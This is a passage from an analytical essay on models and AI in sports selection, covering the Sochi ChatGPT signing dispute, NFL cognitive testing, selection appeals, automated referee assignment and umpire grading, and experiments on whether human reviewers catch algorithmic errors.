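Such research also helps players who would have been left out on the basis of traditional averages. England picked several of them after only a few county matches, including the tall spinner Tom Hartley, whose style resembled that of a bowler with a proven record in India. Banning the use of models in selection would have protected Anderson's place at the expense of players like Hartley.

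### Two accounts of a signing in Sochi

According to beIN Sports' *Robert Moreno and the use of ChatGPT that defined his time at Sochi*, Andrei Orlov, a former general director of the Russian football club Sochi, publicly alleged in January 2026 that Moreno had used ChatGPT to design training, prepare for matches and plan travel. Moreno, a former Spain coach, had left Sochi the previous September. Orlov said that one itinerary for a trip to Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east, would have kept the players awake for 28 hours, and that the club had it changed.

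Orlov also said that when Sochi were considering three forwards, Moreno gave ChatGPT their statistics from Wyscout, a football database. ChatGPT rated Artur Shushenachev the strongest, by Orlov's account, and the club signed him. He failed to score in ten league matches, according to Information Age.

Moreno denies this. In an open letter reported in theScore's *Former Spain coach Moreno denies using ChatGPT to manage Sochi*, he wrote that he had never used ChatGPT or any other AI to prepare matches, decide line-ups or choose players. TheNigeriaLawyer relays an interview in which he said he had used ChatGPT only for occasional translations. He said the club's sporting department had proposed Shushenachev because he himself didn't know the market in Kazakhstan, the player's home country. Shushenachev scored in the cup and then got injured. Moreno also said that he left by mutual agreement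 after poor results, that Orlov had left before him after professional disagreements, and that the club had issued no statement confirming Orlov's story. The beIN article cites confirmation by "club officials" but names only Orlov.

On this evidence, nobody outside the club can tell who is right. Even if Orlov is right, Moreno can't have been solely responsible for the transfer, because someone at the club had to approve the contract. By Orlov's own account, executives looked at the travel plan closely enough to object to it, so they could have questioned the striker's transfer too.

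A one-page record of the signing would have settled most of the dispute. It would have listed who first proposed Shushenachev and when, which tools the staff consulted, the questions they asked and the answers they got, and who approved the deal. An email from the sporting department that predated any chat would support Moreno's account of who proposed the player. A chat containing three names and a request to choose between them would disprove his denial.

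The record could not show how much weight Moreno gave to the answer. Showing that would require each staff member to rank the candidates in writing before seeing ChatGPT's ranking. If Moreno had put Shushenachev third and then moved him to first, the influence would be obvious. Written rankings also protect coaches, since Moreno can hardly prove that he never asked a question. At the time of the interview, he was looking for a new club while publicly associated with this story.

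A chatbot's opinion of three forwards is also weaker evidence than a simulation built for the purpose. One vendor told Sky Sports that to judge a signing it would simulate a team's whole season 100,000 times with the new player in it. The simulation's data may be wrong, but it estimates how the player would change the team's results, which is what the club wants to know. ChatGPT, given a table of goals and shots, may not account for the quality of the defences each player faced. A club can easily test whether ChatGPT's answer is stable by removing the names, shuffling the order and asking twenty times, since a favourite that keeps changing gives the club no information about the players.

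### C.J. Stroud's leaked score

NFL teams take turns choosing college players in a draft every year. A player's first contract depends on how early a team picks him, so doubts about him just before the draft can cost him money.

About half of NFL teams use a test by S2 Cognition. Beaton and Radnofsky's *NFL*, a Wall Street Journal article from January 2024, describes one task, in which a shape with a missing corner flashes on a screen and the player has to say which corner was missing. The test covers skills such as pattern recognition and impulse control, and S2 ranks each player against others. Teams are most interested in the results of quarterbacks, who lead the offense and have a few seconds to decide where to throw.

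In April 2023, the reporter Bob McGinn published what he believed to be the S2 Cognition test scores of that year's leading quarterbacks. Sports Illustrated's *S2 Cognition Test Cofounder Addresses Leaked QB Scores* (2023) lists them as 98 for Bryce Young, 96 for Will Levis, 79 for Anthony Richardson, 46 for Hendon Hooker and 18 for C.J. Stroud. A podcast by McGinn's outlet, Go Long's *C.J. Stroud and the 'S2' debate*, discussed how much of a "red alert" Stroud's result was.

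Stroud's score meant that he had done better than 18% of the comparison group, but many reports gave it simply as 18%, which sounds as if he had got most of the answers wrong. His college coach, Ryan Day, told Eleven Warriors (2023) that the test produces ten separate scores, and called it "a little irresponsible" to judge a player by one leaked number. Day suspected that somebody had leaked it for strategic reasons. A team that hoped to pick Stroud later would have had a motive, though there is no evidence against any particular team.

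The Carolina Panthers picked Young first and the Houston Texans took Stroud second. Young had a poor first season. Stroud threw 23 touchdown passes, had the league's lowest interception rate, and won the award for the best attacking newcomer.

A low scorer's success is real evidence against the test but far from a refutation, although many people concluded that the test had failed. S2 claims only that players who score below 20 are less likely to succeed, so some of them should still do so. Suppose that 30% of quarterbacks succeed overall, but only 15% of low scorers do if the test works. A low scorer's success is then half as likely if the test works as it is if the test is worthless. Someone who had thought both equally likely should now put the chance that the test works at one in three. A few results in the other direction would reverse that change.

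Beaton and Radnofsky report that S2 flagged Stroud's score as potentially invalid as soon as it came in. This happens to a dozen or two of the nearly 1,000 prospects tested each year, for instance because a player is tired or distracted. If the score was mostly noise, Stroud's success is not evidence for or against the test.

This explanation is plausible, but it appeared in an article published after he had become a star. Before the draft, S2's co-founder Brandon Ally had said that two of the leaked scores were wrong, and that one prospect had taken the test late at night and done much better on a retest, but he gave no names. A company that can declare scores invalid after it knows how the players turned out can explain away any failed prediction. S2 could remove the suspicion that it did this by having an outsider check when it flagged each score.

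Stroud's career isn't over either, so anyone who judges the test by one player will have to keep revising that judgment. Go Long's *Real Football*, from a later season, describes the Texans as contenders but says their attack "has sputtered".

### The evidence for the test

Better evidence comes from groups of players. Pro Football Network's *What Is the S2 Cognitive Test* describes the test company's analysis of the 117 quarterbacks it had tested, 27 of whom had become starters. The starters' scores explained 28.7% of the differences in career passer rating, a measure of how well a quarterback throws. College passing accuracy explained 13.5%, and the Wonderlic, an older intelligence test, explained almost none.

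For a single test, 28.7% is impressive, but using the test reduces the typical error in predicting a player's rating by only about 16% compared with guessing the average for everyone. If the company calculated the 28.7% from the 27 starters, the true figure could plausibly be from 4% to 58%. The other 90 quarterbacks never became starters, so the analysis can't show whether the test would have identified them in advance. Some players also took the test after they had succeeded. Drew Brees, one of the elite scorers the article lists, had retired by the time he took it.

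Ally defended the test to Beaton and Radnofsky by asking them to suppose that it misses 20% of the time. Whether that would be good depends on the base rate. In S2's own group of 117 quarterbacks, 77% did not become starters, so predicting without any test that none of them would become starters would have been wrong only 23% of the time.

*Head in the game* (2025) notes that S2 lacks published evidence that it predicts performance in the NFL. The study examined a competing test, the Athletic Intelligence Quotient, in 42 quarterbacks. Reaction time explained 13% of the variation in career value and 8% of the variation in an overall quarterback rating, beyond what draft position explained. This is the right comparison because a team needs to know what a test adds to its scouts' opinion.

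The results probably overstate the benefit. The researchers tried four abilities against several measures of performance and kept those that were statistically significant, which tends to favour chance findings. They did not test the resulting formulas on new players, and the test's vendor had assembled the data. Higher scores were also not always better, since among quarterbacks with average or poor decision-making scores, those with better spatial skills made more plays that risked losing the ball.

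The evidence is good enough to justify studying such tests, and perhaps using them to plan how to teach a new player. The Green Bay Packers' general manager said the team uses its own test mainly for that, according to Field Level Media's *Prospects might take a pass on 'cognitive tests' at Scouting Combine* (2024). But the evidence is much too weak to justify passing over a player whom scouts rate highly. The Texans' head coach said S2 had played no part in choosing Stroud, although he said so after the choice had turned out well.

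The same article reports that Stroud's agents, citing the leak, told all 32 teams in 2024 that their clients would take no cognitive or psychological tests at that year's main scouting event. A team learns nothing about an individual client from an agency's refusal on behalf of all its clients, whereas a prospect who refuses alone looks as if he has something to hide.

### What a deselected athlete can challenge

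Prospects can't appeal against their place in the draft, and footballers and cricketers normally can't appeal against being left out for one match. Under FIFA's transfer rules, an established footballer who has appeared in fewer than a tenth of the club's matches in a season can end the contract early, but can't use those rules to demand selection.

Appeals are more common in national teams for the Olympics and similar events, where governing bodies publish their selection criteria in advance. In Britain, an athlete usually appeals within the governing body first, and may then be able to appeal to Sport Resolutions, an independent dispute service. The panel mainly considers whether the selectors followed their policy, were free of bias and made a rational decision. It does not consider whether it would have picked somebody else. If the athlete wins, the panel often sends the decision back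 to the selectors, who may reach the same result again using the correct process.

Selection can depend on how a criterion is worded. In a 2012 case, Britain's rhythmic gymnastics group had to reach a set score at a test event to be nominated for the London Olympics. They fell 0.273 points short in the first round but beat the score later in the event. British Gymnastics held that only the first round counted. The gymnasts appealed, and the arbitrator, who had to interpret the criterion rather than judge their ability, agreed that the policy could reasonably be read to cover the whole event. The group competed in London.

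Australian Olympic selection rules have traditionally allowed an appeal on four grounds: the federation misapplied its criteria, gave the athlete no reasonable opportunity to meet them, was actually biased, or had no material on which it could reasonably base the decision. Canada's sport dispute code favours the athlete more, because the federation must prove that it set its criteria properly and followed them before the athlete has to show that she should have been selected.

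Athletes can occasionally challenge the selection criteria themselves. When the pandemic led organisers to cancel an Olympic boxing qualifier in 2021, officials filled the places from rankings based on earlier events. The Canadian boxer Mandy Bujold had missed those events because of pregnancy and childbirth. The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that the criteria had to accommodate women in her position. A model that treats missing results as poor form would disadvantage the same women, but they could not object unless they knew it did this.

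### When the criterion is a model

Suppose a cycling federation buys a model that forecasts riders' Olympic performance, and leaves out a rider because her forecast is slightly lower than a teammate's. Her chances on appeal depend on the wording of the selection policy. If the policy lists every permitted criterion and the model is not among them, the federation has broken its own rules, and she should win if she finds out that it used the model. If the policy allows selectors to consider "any other relevant factor", as discretionary policies often do, the federation has probably followed it, and she may lose her appeal without ever seeing the forecast used to exclude her.

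An undisclosed model also weakens the other grounds. A rider has no reasonable opportunity to meet a standard she doesn't know exists, but she can't make that argument unless she learns about the standard. The model also makes it harder to argue that the selectors had no material for their decision, because a forecast from thousands of simulations looks substantial. The panel would need someone who could explain whether a difference of half a percentage point is meaningful.

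Full disclosure could leave her better off than she is with a coach's hunch. She could check whether the model used the right race times and whether its data included the fact that she had ridden one event with a broken wrist. Correcting an error and running the forecast again might take an hour, which matters when the deadline for Olympic entries is days away. In Canada, federations bear the burden of proof, so they have a strong reason to insist on access when they buy a model. If the vendor refuses to explain the forecast, the federation may be unable to show that it followed its own criteria.

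The one good reason for secrecy is to keep tactics from opponents in team sports. If England had published why they preferred Glenn to Dean, Australia would have learned which part of the innings England planned to attack. This concern applies much less to a rider's forecast time. Even in cricket, the coach could tell the player the reason in private. A federation could show an arbitrator the full calculation in confidence. The rider's teammate should also have a hearing, since she will lose her place if the appeal succeeds.

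## Automated rating and assignment of referees and umpires

Leagues select referees much as federations select athletes. They decide who works each game, including the final, and an official who isn't chosen can lose income and standing. In European basketball, software now picks the crews. In American baseball, the league grades umpires on whether they called each pitch correctly, so an umpire's record contains thousands of small decisions for which the right answer is nearly certain.

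### EuroLeague's 14 rules

Three referees work each game in the EuroLeague, Europe's leading men's club basketball competition. On 28 September 2026 the organiser, Euroleague Basketball, announced that an AI system would determine these crews. NewsIT's *Euroleague* (2026) reproduces the statement in Greek. The system uses the referees' hierarchy, the schedule, earlier assignments, workload and the features of each game. It applies 14 rules in three areas: sporting criteria, schedule and workload, and integrity. Some rules concern the mix of nationalities in a crew and how often a referee has officiated the same team's games. The statement does not give the full list of rules or their weights.

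A round of ten games needs 30 referees, and there are about 4 × 10²⁴ ways to divide them among the games, which helps explain why the league wanted software. Scheduling software often gives each arrangement penalty points for breaking rules and looks for the lowest total. EuroLeague did not describe its own calculation in the statement. In an invented example, the best referee available for a difficult game has also worked the home team's last two games. If assigning that referee to a third game in a row adds five points and using a less experienced referee adds three, the software selects the less experienced one. If the penalties are reversed, it selects the best referee. Any such system needs a decision about which penalty should be higher, and data cannot settle it because it depends on how much the league values experience compared with the appearance of impartiality.

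People argued about such priorities before the software existed. For the 2025 postseason, officiating director Daniel Hierrezuelo chose 28 referees based on performance, experience and consistency, according to Euroleague Basketball's *Referees named for the 2024–25 Turkish Airlines EuroLeague Playoffs*. Warnick (2025), in *Referee assignments raise eyebrows ahead of EuroLeague playoffs*, questioned spreading playoff games among so many referees instead of using a smaller and arguably better group. The 2026 statement lists a balanced distribution of assignments among the system's aims, so the software may make the practice Warnick questioned permanent.

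Performance grades are not among the inputs listed in the statement, though the hierarchy presumably reflects them. Ranking referees by quality requires judgement, while counting how often a referee has worked with a team requires only correct records. A mistake in the ranking could affect assignments all season, so a referee who feels unfairly treated would do better to question the ranking than the software.

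### Who approves the crews

According to the statement, the system determines the crews, and no one is mentioned who approves or can change them. Infobae's *La Euroliga de básquet incorpora la inteligencia artificial* (2026) also describes the system as deciding who referees each game, but then calls it a support tool for the people who plan the assignments. If Hierrezuelo's staff can reject a crew, the system informs their decision, but if they only publish the list, it makes the decision and would be one of the few systems in sport that officially do so.

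The Basketball Champions League, a rival competition, was clearer about its own software. Its referee manager wrote in *Letter from BCL Referee Manager* (2025) that a new nomination system was "enabling me to assign the best officiating crews", so referees there at least know that the manager chooses the crews.

The Greek basketball federation wants to go further. ekriti.gr's *ΕΟΚ* (2026) reports that the federation's president, Vangelis Liolios, announced that AI would gradually take over about 30,000 referee appointments in national and local competitions, without human intervention. The appointment committees would remain responsible, as the law requires, even though they would not make the appointments. For the top professional league, where arguments about referees are most heated, Liolios instead proposed that the league itself appoint the referees, with the clubs' agreement.

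EuroLeague also does not say in its statement what referees learn about the reasons for their assignments or how they can contest them. Neither NewsIT nor Infobae reports an objection from a referee or a club, but the system had been in use for only one round, and referees who depend on the league for work have reason to keep quiet.

Explicit rules should make assignments easy to explain. After each round, the league could tell a referee that she missed a game because she had worked with one of the teams twice that month. It could also report how many difficult games each referee had received. Without such reports, a referee low in the hierarchy may get few chances to show that she deserves a higher place. It is unclear whether the system will choose crews for the decisive games. *Euroleague Basketball confirms eight referees for the Final Four* (Askounis, 2026) reports that the Officiating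 Department selected the referees for that year's season-ending tournament, a few months before the system's debut.

### Baseball's margin of error

The plate umpire in baseball stands behind the catcher and judges every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The pitch is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, a space above home plate between roughly the batter's knees and chest, and a ball if it doesn't. An umpire makes about 150 of these calls in a game. Cameras track each pitch, and Major League Baseball (MLB) uses the data to grade the umpire afterwards.

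The grade allows for a margin of error. For years, MLB forgave wrong calls on pitches up to two inches outside the zone. Under the five-year contract it negotiated with the umpires' union in December 2024, the margin is three-quarters of an inch on either side of the zone's edge, or about a quarter of the ball's width.

This margin acts as a threshold for which errors count against an umpire. Umpires had a union negotiating for them when the league changed it, unlike the footballers whose injury dashboards turn red at a vendor's default. The umpires accepted a stricter standard, presumably in exchange for something else, since the same contract covers pay. In the previous contract, the union had agreed to cooperate in developing an automated strike zone. An umpire also sits on the eleven-member committee that approved the challenge system for 2026, but a single vote gives umpires little power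 to block anything.

Umpires' grades for calling pitches are one factor in whether MLB picks them for the postseason, which brings extra pay and prestige. The grades do not determine who becomes a crew chief, the umpire who leads a crew of four. Ángel Hernández, a Cuban-born umpire, sued MLB in 2017, alleging racial discrimination in World Series assignments and promotions to crew chief. MLB replied that it looked for leadership and the ability to manage difficult situations, and that he had not shown enough of either. His lawyers argued that his year-end evaluations made his work look worse than it was.

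A federal court ruled for MLB in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. The appeals court accepted that the gap between the promotion rates of white and minority umpires was not statistically significant. MLB promotes so few crew chiefs that even a large gap could be statistically insignificant, so the result is weak evidence that the process was fair. Pitch-tracking data could not settle the case either, because the dispute was about qualities that cameras don't measure.

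Cameras that measure an umpire's work can make it fairer to players. A 2011 study by Christopher Parsons and colleagues in the *American Economic Review* found that umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. The difference largely disappeared in stadiums where an early camera system monitored the calls.

### Errors on the scoreboard

AI News lists MLB's 2026 challenge system alongside electronic line calls in tennis and semi-automated offside in football as technology for defined categories of calls. In MLB's system, the umpire still judges every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call immediately. The scoreboard then shows where the ball went, and the call stands or changes within seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the challenge fails.

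Outsiders could already estimate umpires' errors before 2026, because MLB had published pitch locations for years. A website called Umpire Scorecards used them to publicly rate umpires after each game. But MLB kept its own grades confidential. An overturned call is an official finding, visible to the whole stadium, that a particular umpire was wrong.

In a trial during spring training in 2025, players won about half of their challenges. Umpires' overall error rate was lower, because players mostly challenge calls that look wrong to them. Suppose an umpire makes 9 errors in 160 calls, and players challenge four calls and win two. The umpire has an overturn rate of 50% and an accuracy of 94%, and seven of the nine errors go unchallenged. An equally accurate umpire who works with catchers who judge pitches better will have more calls overturned, so the overturn rate depends partly on the players'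 skill.

Spanish football has a similar problem with selection. Its referees' committee analyses the most relevant decisions of each round in a public video series, and Europa Press' *El CTA usará IA en 'Tiempo de Revisión'* (2026) reports that the committee will use AI to find the best incidents. The AI's choice of incidents could affect referees' reputations, even though the AI does not grade them. A random sample of decisions would give a fairer picture of a referee's work, but it would be less interesting to watch.

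The challenge system also has no margin of error. If an umpire calls a strike on a pitch that misses the zone by half an inch, a challenge will overturn the call, but under the 2024 contract's margin the same error would not count against the umpire's grade. Using two standards is reasonable because the batter is entitled to the correct call, while the employer wants to know whether a good umpire could have seen the difference.

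Cameras locate the ball very precisely, but the correct call also depends on how people have defined the strike zone. In the rule book, the zone is a three-dimensional space whose height depends on the batter's stance. For challenges, MLB uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. A curveball can therefore clip the front of the rule book's zone and miss the rectangle.

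### Who is the best umpire?

In this invented example, three umpires each make 160 calls in a game. A call is "close" if the pitch is within two inches of the strike zone's edge. The last row is an estimate of how many runs the teams lost because of wrong calls. A wrong call on the first pitch to a batter usually has little effect, but one made with three balls and two strikes can turn a walk into a strikeout.

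| | Umpire A | Umpire B | Umpire C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close calls | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Errors on close calls | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Errors on other calls | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All calls correct | **94.4%** | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Close calls correct | 70% | **78%** | 75% |
| Cost of errors, in runs | 1.4 | 1.3 | **0.9** |

Umpire A has the best record over all calls, largely because A had fewer difficult pitches to judge. Umpire B has the best record on close calls. Umpire C made the most errors, including two on easy pitches, but the errors came when little was at stake.

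The margin of error can change the ranking again. Suppose three of A's errors and seven of B's were within three-quarters of an inch of the edge. If errors that close were not counted, A would have six errors and B four, so B would move ahead. With a margin of two inches on either side, both would have a perfect score. A wide margin protects umpires from blame for nearly impossible calls, but it also hides differences in skill.

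Of these measures, the effect on runs best describes how errors affected the teams, but it is a poor basis for promotion because umpires can't choose when a difficult pitch arrives. Accuracy on close calls is fairer because it compares umpires on similar tasks, but it is noisier because it relies on fewer calls. An umpire who works 30 games behind the plate in a season would make 4,800 calls, perhaps 1,200 of them close. Luck alone could easily make two equally good umpires differ in accuracy by almost one percentage point on all calls, or by more than three on close calls.

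A league that picks postseason umpires by working down such a list would often be choosing between umpires it can't tell apart. It would be more honest to treat umpires with similar scores as tied and choose between them by experience or rotation. The union has an interest in this choice as well as in the margin, because the measure can determine who works in the postseason even if nobody changes a grade.

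### What the grade leaves out

Umpires are in a better position than most athletes to contest a score because they can look at the pitch again. A footballer flagged as an injury risk can't prove that she wouldn't have got injured, and a quarterback can't show how he would have played for another team. Calling balls and strikes is also a narrow task that an umpire performs thousands of times a season, so MLB can measure accuracy directly instead of forecasting it from a test.

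Besides calling pitches, an umpire has to calm angry managers and decide when a warning is enough. Counting ejections would not measure this well, since an umpire who ejects few people may be good at defusing arguments or may just tolerate abuse. Supervisors can assess these skills by watching, but that brings back the personal judgement that measurement was supposed to limit, as Hernández's lawsuit shows. Promotions based on pitch calling alone would be easier to check, but MLB might then put umpires who call pitches very well in charge of crews they can't lead.

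This difficulty is greater in basketball, because whether contact is a foul often depends on how much it affected the play. A reviewer who grades that decision is giving a second opinion, even if a computer stores the result as a number. The calls with clear answers are also the easiest to automate. According to AI News, NBA commissioner Adam Silver expects out-of-bounds calls to become automatic. As leagues automate such calls, a larger share of a referee's remaining work will be decisions that are hard to grade.

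## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct a model's errors

When software scores or ranks people in sport, the usual safeguard is a person who can reject the result. A doctor examines a rugby player whose mouthguard has flashed an alert, and three experts must agree before a flagged blood passport leads to a charge. A club can rarely tell from its records whether reviewers catch the model's errors, because often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can compare people who saw the model's advice with people who didn't.

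*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that summarises earlier research on people, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as when a physiotherapist rests a healthy player because the system marks her red. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, as when a physiotherapist lets a limping player train because the system marks her green. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

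### How well experts predict without a model

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting people's health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. More experience did not help the experts catch up, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview information.

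This is a good reason to distrust a coach who says he just knows, but a weaker reason to trust any particular model. Although formulas beat experts on average, a given injury score may do no better than chance at a new club. The advantage of formulas also varies by task. Simple rules for diagnosing an illness have rarely beaten doctors, and where the two differ, it is often because they use different thresholds for calling someone ill.

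There is also evidence from sport that experts overrate their foresight. In *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler (2013) used 407 trades of NFL draft picks, which are turns to choose a player, to work out what teams gave up for an early pick. On the chart that teams used to value picks, the first was worth three times as much as the 16th. Teams were also impatient, and gave up picks in the following year's draft at an implied interest rate of 136% a year.

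The researchers then estimated each player's worth to the team, based on what a veteran of the same quality would cost, and subtracted the player's pay. This surplus rose through most of the first round, and the last player chosen in the round gave his team a larger surplus, on average, than the first. Over their first five years, first-round players started no games in 15.3% of their seasons and were selected for the all-star game in 12.8%.

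Massey and Thaler attribute the high prices largely to overconfidence. They cite research in which experts became more overconfident as they received more information, and teams collect more information as the draft approaches. But the study measured prices rather than confidence, and a team might reasonably overpay for a small chance of a superstar. The researchers reply that trading an early pick for several later ones produced more starts without lowering the chance of getting an all-star. Their data also predates a 2011 collective agreement that made top picks better value by cutting their pay. The study did not compare teams with a model, so it can't show that a cognitive test like the one C.J. Stroud took would have chosen better.

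### What happens when people get advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision.

People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.64 counts as medium to large. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

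One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human review will work better for some outputs in sport than for others. Doctors are good at examining players after a head-impact alert. Predicting which healthy player will get injured next week is probably more like spotting fake reviews, because nobody is good at it. A physiotherapist who overrules an injury score on instinct may therefore make the prediction worse, provided the score is any good.

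The losses are not inevitable. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking requests for default judgments, which courts issue against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. The assistant alone did better than unassisted people on every legal requirement. People who used it did better still on most requirements, because they caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some. It probably helped that they could check the requirements one at a time. A physiotherapist can't check an injury score of 16% this way, because it doesn't break down into claims they can verify.

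The form of the advice also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI had answered incorrectly. A kind of help called top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On the others, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. Help based on subtasks produced no clear gain, even on the questions the AI had answered correctly.

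### Two experiments on choosing people

The experiments most similar to selection in sport come from hiring. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

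The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money. One group decided without a model's help. A second group saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

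Few participants deferred to the models. Even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. However, the researchers did not test the models on separate data, so the advice may have been better than a real employer could expect.

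The advice still changed who was chosen overall. Participants without a model favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model, which favoured men, also favoured men. The fair model did not remove the bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues describe their result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias, which is right for single decisions, but participants who ignored most of the advice still passed on some of the model's bias, despite the warning.

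In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington found much stronger effects. They analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants first chose without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from a simulation that the researchers controlled.

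For high-status jobs, participants who had no AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when a simulated AI had a moderate bias towards white candidates, modelled on real AI systems, and that was almost exactly the rate at which the AI recommended them. It rose to 90% when the bias was severe and the AI recommended both white candidates and neither of the others. A severe bias in the opposite direction lowered it to 9%. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still influenced by them in some conditions.

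The 90% figure applies only to an AI that never recommends anyone from one group. The qualified candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie made no mistake in any single case. The participants were also not especially careful. They chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the trials, and the researchers discarded those trials.

The candidates were equal and the deadline was short, which may largely explain why these participants followed the AI so closely while the European professionals did not. The professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. They had also stated which characteristics mattered to them before they saw any advice, which may have made them stick to their own view. Selection in sport sometimes resembles the American experiment more closely. Jon Lewis used simulations to choose between cricketers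 when he wanted both. A tie-breaker that slightly favours one type of player can shape a squad over several seasons without any single selection looking wrong.

### How far the results apply to coaches and doctors

Few controlled experiments have tested how coaches, team doctors, physiotherapists or athletes respond to a model's advice. The survey of 130 coaches who use wearables recorded only how much influence the coaches thought the devices had. In the trial on cyclists' blood passports, evaluators' judgments could be checked against known answers, but there were only two evaluators. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) uses professional tennis to study the reverse case, in which a machine corrects a person.

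*Comment on "Black Box Prediction Methods in Sports Medicine"* (2022) nevertheless defends systems that recommend treatments or training, partly on the grounds that they can support a practitioner who stays involved in the decision. That design is reasonable, but its safety depends on what the practitioner does when the recommendation is wrong, and few people have tested this in sport.

Research on experts in other fields suggests that senior staff may ignore advice more often than they accept it blindly. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises an experiment in which 70 national security professionals relied on an algorithm's forecasts less than 301 laypeople did, and heavily discounted any advice they received. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), medical students who were more able, more senior or more confident were less likely to follow AI advice. Able people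 have good reason to rely on their own judgement, but confidence justifies this only if it matches ability, and evidence from the NFL draft suggests that it often doesn't.

The hiring studies probably apply best to scouting. A scout with a database of unfamiliar players resembles a recruiter with a pile of CVs, and may have just as little time for each. The studies apply less well to a physiotherapist who sees the same 25 players every morning, knows who slept badly, and can ask a flagged player how her hamstring feels. The participants couldn't ask questions. They also had no manager who wanted a particular answer, so the experiments may understate the pressure on club staff.

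*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks, and that little of it examines how people oversee AI at work. A club that wants to know whether its doctors catch a model's errors will therefore have to test them.

A club could use old cases to test, at fairly low cost, whether its physiotherapists correct a model's errors. If it has records from a season before anyone acted on the model's flags, it could give the physiotherapists 100 player-weeks from that season with the model's scores, after replacing some of the scores with wrong ones. The club should tell them in advance that such tests happen. If they accept nearly all the wrong scores, the club learns that its review rarely corrects errors before one of those errors harms a player.

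### Ben Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms (Green, 2021). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error.

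A football club could, for example, buy an injury score that nobody has tested on women and that the vendor describes as decision support. The club's lawyers approve it because a doctor makes the final decision. The doctor has 25 names to review before training and no data on how often the score is wrong, so she approves most of what she sees. When a player rated low risk tears a ligament, the vendor and the club can both say that the decision was the doctor's, although she had no way to know when to reject the score.

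The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) notes that overseers often have many cases and tight schedules. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the Washington researchers write that rules requiring a human in the loop also fall short in hiring. They call for regulation that covers unintentional harms and for funding for impact assessments.

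The claim that people can't correct a model's errors seems too strong as a general rule. The reviewers of default judgments caught most of the errors, and Green himself cites a case in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Performance depends on the task, the time available and what the reviewer knows. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. That is plausible, although a reviewer's prejudices can also influence the decision most in those cases.

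Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on European law, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as correcting bias. A player who loses her place may reasonably want to hear it from someone who knows her and can explain the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the model. For *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and Thalmann (2025) held workshops with 12 current and prospective workers' representatives from different industries. The representatives considered personnel selection the most worrying use of AI in managing staff, and listed human oversight among their requirements for accepting AI at all. Twelve people can't speak for workers in general, but their wish for a human reviewer doesn't depend on whether the reviewer improves accuracy.

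These replies justify having a reviewer, but they don't refute Green's argument that a reviewer can't substitute for evidence that the model works. Talking to a sympathetic doctor can comfort the player, but it doesn't provide accountability if the doctor can't change the outcome.

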